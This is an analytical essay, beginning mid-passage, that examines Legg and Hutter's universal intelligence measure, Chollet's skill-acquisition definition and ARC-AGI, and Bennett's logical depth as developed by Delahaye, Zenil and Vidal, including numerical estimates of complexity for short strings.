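Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the third and nothing in the others. A generalist gets 0.6 in each. The table also lists the complexities on a second reference machine.

| Environment | K and weight, first machine | K and weight, second machine | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
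| First | 2 bits, 0.25 | 6 bits, 0.0156 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 bits, 0.125 | 7 bits, 0.0078 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 bits, 0.0313 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Υ of the specialist** | 0.031 | 0.5 | | |
| **Υ of the generalist** | 0.244 | 0.314 | | |

The generalist scores nearly eight times as much as the specialist on the first machine, as one would expect from Legg and Hutter's informal definition. The specialist scores higher on the second machine, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

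### Dependence on the reference machine

No complexity in the table changes by more than four bits. A difference of four bits hardly matters for the complexity of a long string, but in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent, so four bits multiply or divide a weight by 16. The third environment's weight is multiplied by 16 and the first's is divided by 16, which changes their relative importance by a factor of 256. The formula also gives the most weight to the environments with the shortest programs, whose order depends most on the choice of machine.

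Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however poor, there is a universal machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. On this machine, an environment that rewards exactly what the agent does has a very short program, and all other environments have longer ones. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

More data would correct a bad choice of machine in Solomonoff's method, but nothing corrects it in Υ, because the weights are part of the definition. The usual reply is to choose a small, natural machine without special instructions for favoured environments. This rules out the contrived cases, but there are many small machines, and people still have to decide which are natural. I think the objection succeeds against Legg and Hutter's aim of an objective measure, because a score has meaning only relative to the machine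 used to define it.

### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. This means nobody can use Υ directly as a test, though it can still serve as a definition.

Legg and Joel Veness developed an approximation in 2011. They generated random programs in a language with only a few commands, used each program as an environment for a limited time, and averaged the rewards an agent collected. Short programs are generated more often, so the sampling weights the environments suitably without computing K. Legg and Veness tried the test on several learning algorithms, and the more sophisticated ones generally did better. This result is encouraging, though all of the agents were quite simple.

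Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test for any system, biological or artificial, at any level of ability and any speed. The examiner can stop it at any time and still get an estimate. In the follow-up project, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, explain that the estimate becomes more reliable the longer the test lasts. In an early trial by the same group, however, people scored about the same as Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm. Since people can do far more than Q-learning, the test must have failed to measure most of what distinguishes them. Randomly generated environments may give people too little opportunity to use their knowledge and reasoning.

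### Computing time and reward

An agent's Υ score does not depend on how much computation it uses. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be any function, even one that no computer could calculate, such as AIXI. Block's machine with its stored conversations would score as well as an agent that worked out the same replies. This can be defended on the grounds that the measure concerns only what an agent achieves, but real agents have to act in time, and much of what seems intelligent about them is that they find good actions without trying everything.

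Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 120. Unlike K, Kt can be computed, and a tester who uses it to weight environments will favour those that run quickly, which makes testing practical. This weighting penalises only the environment's running time, so to penalise a slow agent, the tester has to set deadlines or let the environment move on while the agent is still calculating.

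Critics also object that Υ reduces intelligence to collecting reward. An agent that understood its environment perfectly but cared about something other than reward would score badly. Legg and Hutter can reply that an environment may reward anything, including solving a puzzle or giving a correct explanation, so almost any task fits the framework. They admit a related difficulty in testing animals, where a low score may mean only that the animal has not worked out what the task is, and a low Υ score is ambiguous in the same way.

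Reward can also come from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the money, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. But in the thirteenth round the man shoots players who say yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. The weights in Υ are meant to deal with such cases by counting an environment less the longer it takes to describe, and an arbitrary exception makes the description longer. The lucky player's gains in such environments therefore add little to its score, and it still does badly in simpler environments, which count for more.

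### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach the same skill at a game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that its designers hadn't built the necessary knowledge into it. His score rises with the difficulty of generalising from what the system has seen to what it must do, and falls with the prior knowledge and experience it needed. Υ falls when an agent loses rewards during learning, but it isn't adjusted for what the agent already knew.

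In his 2024 column, Delahaye quotes Christophe Cerisara, an AI researcher in Nancy, on the same ability. Cerisara says that transformers can reuse what they have learned in different contexts, which AI researchers have sought to achieve for years. But by Chollet's definition, the enormous amount of text that GPT-3 needed counts heavily against it, however well it writes.

Chollet also stated his definition mathematically, using the lengths of shortest programs to measure difficulty, knowledge and experience. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that Chollet proves no theorems with this formalism, and calls the formalization unconvincing and "not even sound in a sense". The formula has the same weaknesses as K. Nobody can compute its terms, and for tasks with short solutions their ratios can change a good deal with the reference machine. The criticism doesn't affect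 Chollet's informal idea, since one can count practice games without a theory of program length.

In practice, researchers use the puzzles Chollet designed, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that stored knowledge helps little.

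One entry in the 2025 competition tried to solve the puzzles directly by compression. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a small network on a single puzzle and searches for the shortest description of it, with no earlier training and no outside data. According to ARC Prize, which runs the competition, it solved about 20 to 34 per cent of the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. At the end of 2025 the organisers still considered the second set undefeated and were preparing a third, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to act and learn over time. These results are a year old and are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But CompressARC's score on the first set is good evidence that a search for short descriptions can, on its own, find some rules from very few examples.

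## Delahaye's distinction between random and organised complexity

Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of an object's shortest description, tells us little about how much structure the object has. It is highest for random strings, so shuffling the letters of a novel would raise it. K therefore cannot measure the richness of a living thing, or of a text or anything else that a mind produces. Delahaye (2009) addresses this problem in *Complexité aléatoire et complexité organisée* (Random complexity and organised complexity), a short book based on a 2006 lecture. He argues that computability theory can make the difference between disorder and organisation precise with a second measure, logical depth, which the American physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1977.

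Delahaye and Vidal explain in *Organized Complexity* (2016) that a particular series of coin tosses is worthless despite its high Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that needs a random string could use any other just as well.

### Logical depth

In its simplest form, the logical depth of a string is the number of computation steps its shortest program takes to produce it. Three strings of a million bits each show how it differs from K. The figures for π assume the best methods now known.

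| String | Length of a shortest program | Steps it takes |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A few dozen bits | About a million |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | About a million |
| Binary digits of π from the trillionth onwards | About 2,000 bits | More than a trillion |

Printing any string of a million bits takes about a million steps. The programs for the zeros and the coin tosses do little else, so these strings are as shallow as strings of that length can be. The program for π has to do a lot of computation before it reaches the first digit it prints.

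Delahaye defends the idea with a thought experiment in his column *Qu'est-ce qu'un objet complexe ?*, in Pour la Science (2013). Somebody finds a billion binary digits of π on a tree trunk, written as long and short marks. Weather or insects might have made the marks by chance, but there are 2^1,000,000,000 strings of that length, so it is far more likely that some process calculated the digits and something copied them onto the tree. If the shortest program that produces an object is its most plausible origin, the program's running time is the length of the object's most plausible history.

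A weakness of the simple definition is that the shortest program may be much slower than one only a few bits longer. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, therefore uses two numbers. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps can itself be compressed by at least *s* bits. For the π string, any program that finishes in under a trillion steps apparently has to store the digits. Such a program is about a million bits long and can be compressed to about 2,000, so the string is a trillion steps deep with a significance of roughly 998,000 bits. Bennett treats those bits as ad hoc assumptions that anyone claiming a quicker origin for the string has to accept.

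A thousand zeros are shallow even if a program calculates for a year before printing them, because another short program prints them at once.

Other researchers measure organisation by the length of a program's non-random part. In the string that records each coin toss twice, this part is the instruction to double each digit, and the tosses don't count. Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan call their version sophistication, and Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd call theirs effective complexity. Delahaye considers these ideas about as natural as Bennett's. He is encouraged by a 2010 proof by Nihat Ay, Markus Müller and Arleta Szkola that high effective complexity implies great logical depth.

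### Why depth grows slowly

Bennett proved that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. Suppose that *x* is shallow, so that some program *p* produces it quickly and nobody could shorten *p* by more than 10 bits, and that a fast 50-bit program *q* turns *x* into *y*. Running *p* and then *q* produces *y* quickly. The combined program cannot be compressed by much more than 60 bits, because compressing it further would also give a way to shorten *p* by more than 10 bits. So *y* has a fast program with few ad hoc assumptions, which makes it shallow too.

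Bennett calls this the slow growth law. The law does not hold for K, because adding the results of coin tosses to a file quickly raises its K. Delahaye considers the law a strong argument for logical depth, since it matches what we know of living things. Rats come from other rats and, ultimately, from more than three billion years of evolution, not from a heap of damp rags, as people once believed.

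Bennett's example is a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding a single bacterium hardly changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its organised complexity. As the bacterium multiplies, the available energy falls considerably, but the organised complexity changes little because copying something deep is easy.

### Estimates for images and short strings

No algorithm can compute depth exactly for every string, for the same reasons that none can compute K. Delahaye, Hector Zenil and the ecology researcher Cédric Gaucherel estimated both from compressed images, using file size for K and decompression time for depth. Of their seven pictures, an all-black one had the smallest file and one made of random pixels had the largest. A picture of a microprocessor took the longest to decompress, and the random one was among the quickest.

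That order matches intuition, but the method detects only the structure that the compressor finds. An ordinary compressor treats the digits of π as random, so it would unpack them quickly and make them look shallow.

Short strings need another method, because the decompression instructions can be longer than the string. Delahaye and Zenil (2007), in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, proposed estimating K from algorithmic probability, since programs produce simple strings most often. The coding theorem states that K(s) equals −log₂ of the algorithmic probability of s, to within a bounded error. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, replaced that uncomputable probability with a frequency they could count. If one halting machine in eight produces a string, its estimated complexity is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits.

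They ran every Turing machine with two symbols and up to four states. Each machine reads one square of a tape at a time and follows a table that lists what to do for each combination of state and symbol. With four states the table has eight entries, each with 18 possible instructions, so there are 18^8 = 11,019,960,576 machines. No general method can determine which Turing machines will halt, but mathematicians had already proved that a machine of this size still running after 107 steps will run for ever. The calculation took about nine days on a laptop. About 27 per cent of the machines halted, and together they produced 1,824 different strings, including every string of up to eight bits.

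| String | Share of halting machines | Estimated K in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 2.29 |
| 0000 | 0.250% | 8.64 |
| 0101 | 0.191% | 9.03 |
| 0011 | 0.161% | 9.28 |
| 0000000 | 0.00037% | 18.03 |
| 0101010 | 0.00024% | 18.68 |
| 0001011 | 0.00003% | 21.57 |

Among strings of the same length, repetitive ones generally rank highest. A string of seven zeros appears nearly twelve times as often as 0001011. The ranking changed little as the machines grew. Only 17 of the 128 strings that three-state machines produce changed places.

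Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, including Delahaye, then studied machines with five states in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012). There are about 26.6 trillion such machines, but because of symmetries they had to run only about 9.66 trillion. Nobody then knew the longest time a five-state machine could run before halting, so they stopped any machine still running after 500 steps. In a check on 12.3 billion random machines, only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000.

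The larger experiment let them compare the estimates with something closer to program length, the smallest number of instructions that any machine used to produce a string. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 after adjusting for string length. They also used the running time of the smallest machine to estimate depth. This had a correlation of −0.06 with estimated K after the same adjustment, so depth and K seem to measure different things.

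But one of their examples shows a problem with these depth estimates. The smallest machine that prints "10" twenty times followed by a 1 took 441 steps, longer than for all but 710 of nearly 100,000 strings, yet Delahaye himself describes periodic strings as shallow. The experiment used only the smallest machine for each string, while Bennett also allows for slightly longer programs. A slightly larger machine might well print this string faster.

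### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates of K cannot be literal program lengths on an ordinary reference machine, where K exceeds a string's length by at most a constant. Delahaye and Zenil suggest subtracting the surplus, and point out that this leaves the order of the strings unchanged. But the estimate exceeds the string's length by 1.29 bits for a single 0 and by at least 11 bits for every seven-bit string, so subtracting the same number from every estimate would not remove the surplus.

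Paul Vitányi, a Dutch computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on K, raises a more basic objection to the method, which he calls "only suggestive". The coding theorem allows for an error up to a constant, and Vitányi (2020) argues in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that the constant in its proof is much larger than 100 bits. All the estimates are below 40 bits, so the error could be larger than the estimates themselves.

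Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that he and his colleagues never claimed to have controlled the constant. They had tested whether it matters in practice, and found that two quite different models of computation, cellular automata and Post tag systems, rank short strings much as Turing machines do. The rankings agree best for the most frequent strings. He adds that common compressors have a similar problem with constants and mostly detect repetition, so they miss the rule behind a sequence such as 123456….

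This reply supports the rankings better than it supports the numbers. The theorem only limits the size of the error, which may differ from one string to the next, so it doesn't justify Delahaye and Zenil's earlier argument that an additive constant is the same for every string and so can't affect the order. The agreement between models is therefore the better argument, although it covers only the models they tried. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which applies the method to psychological research, acknowledges that different Turing machines can order short strings differently.

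### Evolution and culture as computation

With Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, Delahaye applies logical depth to the history of the universe. They start from Bennett's proposal that an object's organised complexity is the computation needed to produce it. The slow growth law then implies that an organism or a city must have a long history. But a long history doesn't guarantee organised complexity, because its results can vanish. Hydrogen atoms, for example, are all alike and carry no record of their past. Complexity accumulates only where something stores the results of earlier computation for later computation to build on.

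DNA was the first effective store of this kind, so Delahaye and Vidal consider the origin of life the main threshold in cosmic history. Nervous systems, language, writing and computers followed, each with new ways to store and process information. Science and technology belong to the same series, since researchers start from recorded results instead of rediscovering them.

They offer depth as an alternative to the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measure of complexity, the energy that flows through a system per unit of mass. A painting has no such flow, so it would score zero. A modern processor also does far more computation than an old one with the same energy. These examples show that energy alone is a poor measure of organisation, but they don't show that depth is the right one.

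The argument depends on treating physical processes as computations, and Delahaye and Vidal admit that the theory for this "has not yet been developed in a satisfactory manner". To measure the depth of a cat, one would have to choose how much detail to include when describing it as a string of bits, and decide what counts as a step of computation in a cell. Lloyd and Heinz Pagels had earlier tried counting the entropy produced during an object's history, but Bennett objected that some systems produce a lot of entropy and end up in a trivial state.

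Even with an agreed description, nobody could prove in general that a string is shallow. That would require finding a quick program that produces the string and proving that the program cannot be compressed much, but such proofs are available only for short programs. Someone with enough time could prove that a string is deep by running every program up to the time limit and finding a way to compress each one that produces the string. For now, the claim that organisms and cities are deep is a plausible interpretation of their history, not a measurement.

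### Does long computation imply value or intelligence?

In *Universal Ethics* (2019), Vidal and Delahaye go further and propose organised complexity as an intrinsic value. They say we should preserve and increase it, and support whatever does the same. This explains why burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred, and why an endangered species deserves special protection.

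Depth may be one reason to value something, but other cases suggest that it isn't sufficient. Vidal and Delahaye present the record of Bitcoin transactions as both deep and valuable, because the computation behind it makes it almost impossible to forge. But that computation consists largely of trying numbers until one meets an arbitrary condition, and its value comes from the security it provides. Digits of π from the two-trillionth place are roughly twice as deep as digits from the trillionth, but hardly anyone would think them twice as valuable. Vidal and Delahaye also concede that valuing people strictly by depth would place a genius above an average person. They avoid this by appealing to democracy and social efficiency, which are separate from the individual's depth.

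A long computation does not imply intelligence either. Delahaye gives the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, as an example of a deep object, yet a simple program can draw it by repeating one formula. Bennett's notion of a "wise" object is more promising. A wise object is deep and also makes many other deep objects easy to compute, as a table of answers to a large class of hard problems would. Wisdom is closer to useful knowledge than depth is, though something other than the table has to find the answers.

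In these texts Delahaye does not propose logical depth as a measure of intelligence, though he and Vidal report that other researchers have used approximations of K and depth to classify animal behaviour. They distinguish the time needed to unpack a short program, which depth measures, from the time needed to find one, which they describe as a problem to be solved.

We can infer that depth measures the work behind a product, while compression tests come closer to rewarding the search for short programs. A machine that recites stored digits of π outputs a deep string, but somebody else calculated the digits. Similarly, the replies of Block's machine, which come from stored conversations, are flawed evidence of its intelligence because its programmers did the work behind them.

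Bennett's definition of relative depth could help to separate the two. A string *y* is deep relative to *x* if every near-shortest program that computes *y* from *x* is slow. An examiner would need to know everything a machine had started with, including its program and training data. If the machine's answer was deep relative to all of that, the machine had almost certainly done a long computation. Universal intelligence does not account for computing time, so it could not show this. But a test of relative depth would reward a long calculation of digits and give no credit for a brilliant answer that took only a few steps.
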